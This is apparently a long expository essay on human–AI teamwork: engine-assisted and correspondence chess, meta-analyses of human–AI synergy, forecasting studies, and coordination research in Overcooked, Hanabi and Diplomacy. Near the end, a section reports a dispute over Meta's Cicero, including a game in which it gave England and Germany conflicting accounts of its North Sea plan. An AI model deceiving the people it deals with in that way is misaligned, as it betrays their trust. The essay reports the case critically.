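The engines with the lowest average error mostly played in test matches with longer time limits than the freestyle tournaments, which may have hidden an advantage for the teams. Regan's analysis also took less than 20 seconds for most moves, much less than the players often had, so it could have marked some good moves as errors. An earlier version of the study used Rybka. Many teams had consulted Rybka during their games, which could have inflated their match rate, so Regan switched to Stockfish. The new version removes that bias but doesn't show a clear overall advantage for either side.

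### Which people do well with engines

*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) follows the same people with and without engines. It covers 112 players who had entered team or engine tournaments by 2017, and includes their ordinary tournament games. In engine chess, the person chooses the engine, its settings and its opening book, but not the moves.

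| | Ordinary chess | Team chess | Engine chess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Draws | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average moves by each player | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Effect of 183 more rating points on the chance of winning | +22 percentage points | None detectable | None detectable |

In ordinary chess, 183 extra rating points (one standard deviation in this sample) also reduced the chance of losing by about 16 percentage points, compared with about two percentage points in team chess. A strong player with an engine therefore had almost no advantage over a weak player with an engine. This pattern fits Kasparov's drawn match with Topalov and the victory of ZackS, and it comes from far more games than either.

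The most skilled chess players increasingly stayed away from team events, which could have distorted the comparison. The average rating in team tournaments fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014. But Krakowski and colleagues found the same pattern in 2005–2008 alone, when more strong players took part.

The engine's strength, as measured by its rating, had no detectable effect on results either. Almost everyone could get a leading engine free or for about $60, so opponents' engines differed little. The result therefore doesn't show that players could have used a weak engine without losing.

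Some players nevertheless did consistently better than others. Krakowski and colleagues calculated a separate rating from each person's earlier results in team chess. Players rated one standard deviation higher were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a team game. On a similar rating for engine chess, players one standard deviation higher were 8.4 points less likely to lose. Neither rating rose with ordinary chess skill, and the engine chess rating fell slightly as ordinary skill increased, though the evidence for that is weak.

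The researchers interpret this as a new skill in working with machines. It is the closest the chess data comes to supporting Kasparov's idea of a better process. Their results held when they accounted for the number of games a person had played in the format, so experience alone does not explain them. However, their listed controls do not include hardware. A person with a faster computer or a better opening book would keep winning, and the analysis would count this as personal skill.

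In team chess, each side is a person with an engine, so the study can show which people do better at it, but not whether any of them would beat the same engine playing alone. That comparison became harder as draws increased. Ozymandias, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, calculated that 89% of games in the last big freestyle event, the InfinityChess Ultimate Challenge of 2017, were drawn, excluding forfeits, lost connections and obvious slips.

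### Correspondence chess and the disappearance of wins

If people can add anything to an engine through patience and long-term planning, correspondence chess gives them the best opportunity.

Jon Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship with just two wins, one of them from an opponent's clerical error. The fifth champion, Hans Berliner, had finished with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how a player could still beat an engine-assisted opponent a few years earlier. In one game, a published opening book and the engines of the time recommended castling, which kept an extra pawn. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame was a draw because the defender could block the pawns, and found a rook move that led to a winning endgame instead. The important consequences were too far ahead for the engines to detect.

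Neural-network engines have removed most of these opportunities. In the world championship final, Edwards tried a slow plan against Sergey Osipov in a position with a fixed pawn structure, aiming to induce Osipov to advance one pawn step by step to a square where it would leave Black's position vulnerable. It took 37 moves to get the pawn halfway there. Edwards believed the next step could also be forced, but it would take more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. Edwards tried something else, and the game was drawn at move 119.

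The next championships have been even harder to win. The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 23, 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all of them drawn, according to Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. The International Correspondence Chess Federation, or ICCF, hopes to have 17 players in the following final. If the 34th has the same number, it consists of 136 games, and about 73 had been drawn. If one game in 25 were decisive on average, 73 straight draws would happen only about 5% of the time. The unfinished games might include more wins, though, because players can agree to a draw early but often have to play for a long time to convert an advantage.

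These draws can't show how much the people contribute, because a game stays drawn unless somebody makes a mistake big enough to lose. If an engine alone would hold the draw, a person who finds a better move gets the same half point as a person who copies the engine's first choice.

Suppose an unattended engine makes a losing mistake in one game out of 1,000, and a person's help reduces that to one in 2,000. The person has halved the number of serious errors. If the team then plays the engine alone, it gains on average only 0.00025 points per game over an even score. By the formula used earlier for tournament sample sizes, reliably detecting that edge takes

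(2.8 × 0.0194 / 0.00025)² ≈ 47,000 games

This would require about 350 world championship finals of 136 games each. The draws do show that people don't often damage the engine's play badly enough to lose. With days to check each move, they apparently avoid most of the slips that affected the 2014 Freestyle Battle.

The ICCF has begun to try the unbalanced openings that engine tournaments use to reduce draws. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum discussion started by Uski (2025) in November 2025, players described a trial event for entrants rated around 2500, with openings like those in TCEC. One participant, Harvey Williamson, welcomed a tournament that would not consist almost entirely of draws. The event also breaks ties by number of wins, which cannot separate players when every game is drawn.

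Unbalanced openings should make it easier to tell strong correspondence players from weaker ones. To measure what the people add, organisers would also have to enter engines playing without human help, give them comparable hardware and thinking time, and have them play the same openings from both sides.

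## Experiments on joint decisions by people and AI

Freestyle tournaments rarely showed how a team's engine would have done without human help. In an experiment, researchers can give the same problems to people alone, to an AI alone, and to people who receive the AI's advice. The team shows synergy only if it does better than both the people alone and the AI alone. If the AI is the stronger partner, synergy depends on whether the person's decisions to overrule it improve the results overall.

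### When overruling an AI helps

Suppose an AI makes the right choice in a share a of cases. The person corrects a share r of its mistakes, but also replaces a share s of its correct choices with wrong ones. Then

team's accuracy = a + r × (1 − a) − s × a

The team beats the AI alone only if the person corrects more of the AI's choices than they spoil. If the AI is right with probability a, and the person corrects a fraction r of its wrong choices and spoils a fraction s of its right ones, then r × (1 − a) must be larger than s × a.

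In an invented example, an engine is right in 95 of 100 hard choices. A person repairs 4 of its 5 mistakes and spoils 2 of its 95 correct choices, so the team gets 97 right. A later engine is right in 99.5 of 100, which leaves only half a mistake to repair. If the person still spoils 2 choices, the team can get at most 98, and the person now does harm without having become any worse at chess. The table keeps the person's two rates fixed while the engine improves:

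| Engine alone | Repaired | Spoiled | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 97.0 |
| 97.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 97.4 |
| 99.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 97.8 |

A person who corrects 80% of the last engine's mistakes would improve on it only if they spoiled no more than about one in 250 of its correct choices. In the first row, the person spoils one in 48.

Real people may not keep the same habits. Someone who knows that the engine has improved will probably overrule it less often, and so correct fewer of its mistakes and spoil fewer of its good choices. The engine's remaining mistakes may also be harder for a person to notice, although even a very strong program can make mistakes that an amateur would spot, as KataGo does when it misjudges rings of stones.

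### Choosing between two chess players

A person who overrules an engine both proposes another move and decides which of the two to play. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) gave these two tasks to different programs.

Two neural networks proposed moves without searching ahead. One was a version of Maia that imitates human players rated about 1900. The other was a Leela network of similar strength that had learned entirely by self-play. The team played any move they agreed on, and a third program, called the manager, chose between their moves when they disagreed. Each team played 1,000 games from 500 openings against a version of Stockfish that searched only one move deep.

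| Player or manager | Score against Stockfish |
| --- | --- |
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Stockfish 14 as manager, searching one move deep | 48% |
| Stockfish 14 as manager, best result with deeper search | 50% |
| Manager trained for this team | 54% |
| "Oracle" that tries out both moves | 80% |

A manager that tossed a coin scored between Leela and Maia, so variety alone was not enough to beat the better engine. The trained manager's 54% corresponds to a rating about 100 Elo points higher than Maia's 40%.

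Stockfish 14 was much better at chess than the trained manager but worse at choosing between Maia's and Leela's moves. With its deepest search, it would have scored 94% playing its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it chose badly because it evaluated each move as if a strong player would continue the game. For example, it might pick a sharp attack that wins only with a precise follow-up that Maia and Leela would both miss.

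The trained manager received the position but not the two proposed moves. For each disagreement, the researchers played the game out twice, once after Maia's move and once after Leela's, with the current manager making all later choices. They used the two results to train the next version. The manager therefore learned which player to trust in which positions, given how this team would continue. This required some understanding of chess, since the manager paid more attention to pieces under attack than to other pieces. A simpler manager, which added up weighted features of the position, ended up always choosing the same player.

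The oracle's 80% is probably higher than a better manager could achieve. The oracle tested each move by playing on against the actual opponent program, so its choices drew on Stockfish's replies as well as its own team's strengths, information no real player has.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia but replaced Leela with three successively stronger networks, and used stronger opponents. Both Stockfish and a newly trained manager still improved on Leela alone with the first network, but neither did with the other two. This fits the override calculation, because a weaker partner has fewer useful moves to offer and each wrongly chosen one does more harm. The oracle still improved play a lot while using Maia's moves sparingly, so a few of them were evidently valuable, but the realistic managers couldn't identify them.

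The experiment used Maia in place of human players. Maia matches a little over half of human moves, so it is a reasonable substitute for a person choosing moves, but not for one who can also reason about an engine's weaknesses. The experiment also didn't include a team of two self-play networks for comparison, so it can't show whether Maia's human style mattered or whether any two sufficiently different players would have produced the same result.

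Results from a DeepMind system suggest that neither the players nor the chooser has to be human. According to an account that the economist Tyler Cowen quoted on the blog Marginal Revolution in 2024, Tom Zahavy and colleagues combined up to ten AI players, starting with AlphaZero and training each for a different strategy. If one approach got stuck, the program switched to another. The group played better than AlphaZero alone and was better at puzzles by the physicist Roger Penrose that defeat ordinary engines. In chess, then, the gain comes from having different players and a good way of choosing between them. A person adds something only if they find good moves that another program could not supply, or if they are better at choosing.

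### Averages over many experiments

Outside chess, researchers have tested people on many kinds of task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code.

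They compared these different tasks using a measure called Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, adjusted slightly for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the two partners working alone, by 0.23. On average, then, the experiments found augmentation but not synergy. The result against the better partner varied greatly with the task:

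| Experiments | Team compared with its better member | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying an idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the complete decision, and the person then had the final say. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. The gain in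 those experiments was 0.22, but the evidence is weak because the interval runs from −0.42 to +0.87.

The last two rows show the largest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
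| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

By overriding the AI, people introduced 4 more errors than they corrected in every 100 hotel reviews, but with birds they corrected 17 more than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

A rough calculation supports them. If the AI's mistakes and the people's were independent, someone who always chose correctly when the two disagreed would reach 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds, while someone who tossed a coin each time would get 64% and 77%. People achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement over a coin toss with reviews, but almost three quarters with birds. The assumption of independence may well be wrong for reviews convincing enough to fool both people and the AI.

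People who outperform an AI don't necessarily benefit from its help. *AI assisted teams outperform AI led teams but not human only team* (2026) examined attempts to reproduce the results of published research. An AI working alone succeeded 37% of the time. Experts with AI help did not do measurably better than experts without it, and they detected fewer major errors. Checking the AI's work may have taken their attention away from the paper they were trying to reproduce.

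Neither explanations of the AI's answer nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference to synergy in the 2024 review, although researchers had put much of their effort into these two features. The review's average treats all mistakes as equally serious. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors. With the 99.5% engine in the earlier example, the person spoils about five correct choices for each mistake they fix, so including them helps overall if the mistakes they fix are more than about five times as serious as the ones they introduce.

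These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used older AI that classified or predicted instead of generating text. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. They did worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outlying experiments removed.

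Better AI has therefore not made synergy more common in published experiments. The evidence is limited, though, because only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can show augmentation but not synergy. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models in it are probably at least a generation behind those of late 2026.

In the new analysis, teams that divided the work did better, compared both with people alone and with the better partner. The three earlier experiments hinted at the same result. However, the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with divided work may also differ from the rest in other ways. Errors by the AI agents seem less of a concern, because a model from a different company rechecked 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

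### Feedback and the chance to learn

A person can learn when to overrule an AI only by finding out who was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) reanalyzes the 74 papers in the 2024 review to see how often participants could learn this way. In a typical experiment, people completed about 30 tasks in one session, without practice and without learning the correct answers. Participants were told the outcomes in only 10 of the 74 studies.

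The studies with feedback had better team results. Here too, the figures compare the team with its better member:

| Experimental conditions | Without feedback | With feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to +0.34) |
| With explanations from the AI | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can check whether the AI was right, and so learn which explanations to trust. Without feedback, an explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

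The Max Planck Institute for Human Development concluded in its press release, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, that the earlier verdict was overly pessimistic. The figures don't quite support this, because both estimates with feedback have intervals that include zero, and the +0.30 is based on only 24 results. The clearest finding in the table is the loss when people received explanations but no feedback.

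There is also a more basic difficulty. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so Berger and colleagues had to compare different experiments, which used different tasks, people and AI systems. Suppose feedback has no effect at all, but 70% of the results with feedback come from tasks at which people are better than the AI, compared with 40% of the other results. Taking the averages of +0.46 and −0.54 from the 2024 review, the two groups would score

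0.7 × 0.46 − 0.3 × 0.54 = +0.16

0.4 × 0.46 − 0.6 × 0.54 = −0.14

The difference of 0.30 would arise even if feedback had no effect, and it would be almost as large as the 0.34 that Berger and colleagues estimated for feedback. They repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adding one feature of the experiments that the earlier review had recorded, and the estimated effect of feedback was always in the same direction. A single recorded feature is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but several together could, or one that nobody recorded. An experiment that gave feedback to a random half of its participants would avoid this problem, and Berger and colleagues call for such experiments.

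In three studies with data on individual people over time, participants gradually learned to side with a better-performing AI when useful signals were available. This means they overrule fewer of the AI's correct choices, but by itself it can only bring the team up to the AI's level. To do better than the AI, people have to learn where it goes wrong, and a better AI makes fewer mistakes for them to learn from. If an AI is wrong once in 200 cases, only 14% of people would see it make at least one mistake in 30 tasks.

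### Forecasts of which ventures would succeed

The experiments in the 2024 review and its reanalysis predate current language models. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, used models from late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. They asked people and models to rank 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money each would raise. The people and models made their forecasts between October 31 and November 2, 2025, while the projects were still raising money, so no model could have learned the results in training.

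People and models worked from the same anonymous 500-word summaries. Each model compared every project with every other, in both orders. A group of 346 managers divided the same comparisons among themselves. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on paper, without digital help, while being filmed.

The researchers measured accuracy by the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one:

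| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 |
| The 346 managers together | 0.19 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro combined with the best investor | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro combined with GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |

Gemini ordered 79% of pairs correctly, compared with 67% for the best investor. Adding the best investor to the best model lowered its accuracy, while adding a second model produced a small gain that was not statistically significant. Csaszar told Michigan Ross, the business school where he works, that "if you include a human in the mix, performance decreases."

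This result covers one way of including a human, in which the investors never saw the model's forecasts and the researchers averaged the rankings afterwards, so nobody could selectively overrule the model. Csaszar and colleagues say that people and AI might do better by working together during the forecast. They also warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a person acting as the final filter makes a superior AI's results worse. The losses in the 2024 review make this plausible, but this experiment didn't test it.

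The drop to 0.67 is easy to explain. If two rankings have correlations p and q with the outcome and c with each other, their average has a correlation of about

(p + q) / √(2 × (1 + c))

With p = 0.74 and q = 0.45, a combined result of 0.67 implies that c was about 0.58, which is at the top of the range that Csaszar and colleagues found between the investors and the leading models. The investor was less accurate than Gemini and agreed with it too much to contribute anything new. At that level of agreement, even the best weighting would have given the investor almost no influence. With c = 0.2, a simple average would have scored 0.77, as high as the pair of models.

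In other tasks, people have provided this kind of independent judgement. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an experiment in which combining people's diagnoses with those of AI gave the most accurate results, because the two made different mistakes. Felipe Yáñez and colleagues weighted each partner's judgement by its confidence. According to the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, the combination beat both partners even on tasks where the AI was better than people. In both cases a calculation combined the judgements, as in the Kickstarter study, so nobody needed to know when to overrule the AI. These results are the best evidence that people can still contribute information that a stronger AI lacks. They also suggest that people may contribute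 more by giving an independent opinion than by making the final decision.

The Kickstarter result is less certain than it looks. With only 30 projects, the fall from 0.74 to 0.67 could easily be chance, and even the gap between Gemini and the best investor fell just short of statistical significance. Csaszar and colleagues also identified the best model after seeing the outcomes. An investor choosing in advance among the roughly 19 models tested might have picked a much weaker one, and would then have had more to gain from a second opinion. When the researchers tested the models on another 26 projects, the ranking was only moderately similar to the first, with a correlation of 0.54.

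The comparison also depends on how success is measured. The managers' overall ranking was barely better than chance, but their five favourite projects raised 85% as much money as the five most successful ones. The best investor's five favourites raised only 50% as much. A single project brought in more than a third of all the money, so these percentages depend heavily on whether a forecaster happened to rank it in the top five. An investor who can fund only a few projects would still care more about how much the top five raise than about the order of the other 25.

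## Experiments with people and AI as partners in cooperative games

In Overcooked or Hanabi, each partner makes its own moves and neither can undo the other's, so the team's score depends on how well each predicts the other. This differs from settings where an AI only gives advice, which a person can reject. The usual test for synergy rarely applies because a lone player often can't finish the task, so researchers instead compare how well people do with different partners.

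### Overcooked and a model of human play

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it for 20 points. A game lasts 400 time steps. In some of the five small kitchens the cooks easily get in each other's way, and in one, neither cook can deliver a soup without the other's help.

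One agent learned by self-play, and others trained together in a group of three. For comparison, Carroll and colleagues trained a network to imitate people, using recordings of 12 to 17 human games per kitchen, and then trained an agent with this imitator as its partner. They set aside half of the recordings to build a separate imitator for testing.

The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves. When paired with the test imitator, they struggled to match the score of a plain imitator playing in their place. Some drop in score was unavoidable because the test imitator made mistakes, but an agent trained directly with it scored far higher. The agent trained with the other imitator came closer to that score than the self-play agents did.

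Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with an imitator scored more than both its rivals in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01). However, Carroll and colleagues had removed 41 games, many because the person seemed to be testing the AI instead of cooperating. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.06).

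An AI scores higher when its opponent makes a mistake and lower when its partner does. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI in a competitive game picks a move that guarantees at least 3 points, and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative version, it picks a move that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but gets only 1 when the partner errs.

The agents' habits also caused trouble. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they often kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way. People learned to work around such habits, which may be why the differences were smaller with people than with the imitator.

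Training with the imitator may also have helped because the imitator behaved more erratically than a self-play partner, so the agent practised in a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation, partly because the agents trained in a group did no better than those trained by self-play. But three agents that learn together can easily settle on the same habits, so the group may not have provided much more variety.

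### Varied partners instead of human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested the value of varied training partners with a method called fictitious co-play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random seed. Separate runs can settle on different conventions, as in the earlier example of partners who must both choose A or both choose B. The researchers saved each agent before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end of training. They then trained a new agent to do well with all 96 saved versions, which were frozen so that only the new agent could adapt.

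The unfinished versions turned out to be essential. The table gives the average number of soups that a team delivered per game:

| Partner in the test | Trained with all 96 versions | Trained with finished agents only | Finished agents only, with varied network designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitator of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

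An agent trained only with experts has never encountered a partner that stands still or wanders off, and people in the experiment often stood still.

In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. On average, they delivered more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with any other, including one trained with a model that imitated human play. They also preferred it as a partner. Its habits were closer to theirs: it used its favourite pot about 56% of the time, compared with 57% for people.

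This is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without human data, but weaker evidence that human data adds nothing, because the imitator came from only five recorded games per kitchen, half of which the researchers reserved for testing. The imitator also represented a single typical player, while fictitious co-play trained with 96 partners. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the methods by training with several different imitators.

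Self-play partners all pursue the same reward and differ only in how they pursue it, but a person may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes more moves than onion soup. Every practice partner learns to make onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the fictitious co-play agent spoils it. Adding partners with different tastes would help, but someone has to guess which tastes people might have.

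Later methods create variety more deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) looks for partners whose conventions work badly with one another. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and the paper's agent was the only one to score significantly more than that with people (p = 0.045). The convention from plain self-play suited about half of the situations in which conventions mattered, so an agent limited to that convention would often have been wrong.

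Carroll and colleagues had suggested adding variety in another way, by training one agent in many kitchens. A habit that depends on the position of one pot is useless in the next kitchen, so the agent might learn more general ways of cooperating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the kitchens and the partners. It reports that, in tests with 73 people in two of the original kitchens, the resulting agent coordinated better than the alternatives, which included fictitious co-play.

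### Private conventions in Hanabi

In Hanabi, a hint points out every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. Experienced players give hints extra meaning, for example by treating a hint about a newly drawn card as a request to play it. A program that trains by playing with copies of itself can develop conventions that nobody else would guess.

In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning programs from separate training runs scored slightly above zero out of 25 when they played together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem in stronger programs. Twelve networks trained by one self-play method averaged 23.97 when each played with copies of itself, but 2.52 when they played with one another. One program used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took it to mean "play your second card".

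Hu and colleagues explain their remedy, other-play, with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever and score only if they choose the same one. A match on any of the first nine levers scores 1, and a match on the tenth scores 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine by chance. Two strangers who choose at random among those nine have a one-in-nine chance of matching, so they average about 0.11. Only the tenth lever stands out without prior agreement, and they score 0.9 if both choose it.

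Other-play finds such choices by training a policy π to maximise

average over φ of score(π, φ(π))

where φ is a random relabelling of things that the rules treat alike. In Hanabi these are the five colours. During training, each partner sees the colours under a different random relabelling, so a convention such as "green means discard" no longer works.

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with partners from other runs |
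| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra task in which the program predicts whether each of its own cards is safe to play or discard. It apparently makes the program more likely to rely on what hints literally reveal.

Other-play can't remove every private convention. One of the programs learned to treat a hint of any colour as "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same when the colours are relabelled. The method also needs a list of the game's symmetries, which is easy to write for Hanabi but computationally hard to find in general, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Their alternative trains policies in a series of levels, each learning to play with the one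 below. Hu and colleagues had tried this idea without success, but Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and got results competitive with other-play.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two programs. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. The difference is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 with partners from other runs of the same training method, so working well with other programs did not guarantee that it would work well with people.

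### Which partners people prefer

In 2021, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had 29 people play three games with an other-play program and three with SmartBot, a program whose hand-written rules include common human conventions. The scores did not differ significantly, but the participants clearly preferred SmartBot and found it easier to understand and trust. Three people who scored 24 out of 25 in a game with the other-play program still strongly preferred SmartBot, including one who had 70 points in total with the other-play program and 35 with SmartBot. Experienced players were the most critical of the other-play program, while novices rated the two about equally.

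The laboratory followed this with a study of 241 people and eight programs, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). Programs trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, above those of the rule-based programs. At its simplest level, this method trains a program to use only the literal information in a hint, without assuming any convention. At each higher level, the program is trained to assume that its partner plays at the level below. The fourth level also scored 24.2 when paired with a copy of itself, so a program can be both strong and popular as a partner.

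This time, SmartBot and the other-play program received similar ratings. The new participants may have included fewer experienced players, which would fit the novices' opinions in the earlier study.

The team's score correlated only weakly with people's ratings of their partner (0.20) once the researchers excluded a program that moved at random. The researchers detected no relationship between a program's rating and how well it played with unrelated programs. People disliked obviously bad moves. They could press a button to mark a questionable move, and in 43% of the presses made after the AI played a card, the AI had enough information to determine that the card was unplayable.

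Siu and colleagues suggest that programs be trained to avoid such moves. This seems sensible, but their estimates of how much it would help are uncertain. Without the random program, they compare only seven programs, so any trait the popular ones happen to share will look like a cause of their popularity.

### Diplomacy without messages

Diplomacy mixes cooperation and competition. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and write their orders at the same time. One unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match. Allies therefore need compatible habits even in no-press Diplomacy, the version without messages.

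In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy with the same map and rules for moving, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. The players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand.

In the seven-player game, its results depended on who else was playing. Seven equal players would average 14.3% each. SearchBot, an earlier program listed in the table, combines search with a network trained on human games.

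| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| Program started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did far worse among copies of DORA than DORA did among copies of SearchBot, so DORA was not weak in general. Even two runs of the same method produced incompatible players. The last program in the table used a similar learning method but started from networks trained on human games. It worked best when the researchers kept the original human-trained network to propose moves during training. It did very well among copies of SearchBot but very badly among copies of DORA.

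Later methods keep a program close to human play more precisely. They give each policy π the value

expected score − λ × Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

where τ(a) is the chance that a human-imitating network would choose action a. The sum is zero if π matches the imitator and grows as they diverge. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best choice gives each action a probability proportional to

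τ(a) × e^(score of a / λ)

If people choose order A 80% of the time and order B 20%, but B's expected score is 0.1 higher, the program chooses B 22% of the time with λ = 1, 40% of the time with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.01.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, a program trained using this idea. During planning, Diplodocus models players as having a range of λ values, so some stick closely to human habits and others calculate more. It then chooses its own orders with a low λ, which lets it look for a strong response to the human-like play it predicts.

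Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in which each game had one program and six anonymous human players. They had the two highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third by Elo rating. This is much stronger evidence than DORA's results against SearchBot, because the other players were people.

### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

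Meta's Cicero, introduced in 2022, also negotiated in English. Its planner predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, and stayed close to human play much as Diplodocus did. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 online games then wrote to the other players about the moves the planner had chosen.

Cicero anonymously played 40 games of Diplomacy against 82 people in an online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Each turn lasted five minutes, which left little time for negotiation. Diplodocus, an earlier system, had already beaten most people without exchanging messages, so the league results don't show how much of Cicero's success came from its messages.

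Meta described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to, because its messages were based on moves it was planning at the time. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in 2023, using records of its games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and told Germany once England believed it.

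The disagreement is partly about what honesty requires. A message can match the plan when it is sent and still turn out to be false, because the planner recalculates every turn and does not have to keep earlier promises. This could explain many broken agreements, but it is a weak defence of the North Sea messages, which gave two players conflicting accounts of the same plan.

### Language models as partners

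Modern language models can explain their plans to a teammate without special training, so they may have less need for private conventions. To test whether they also coordinate without talking, researchers need a game with several equally good conventions. The original Tiny Hanabi, a miniature version of Hanabi, has only one best joint policy, so good players will choose it anyway. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) therefore changes the payoffs to create two equally good conventions and a safe alternative with a lower payoff.

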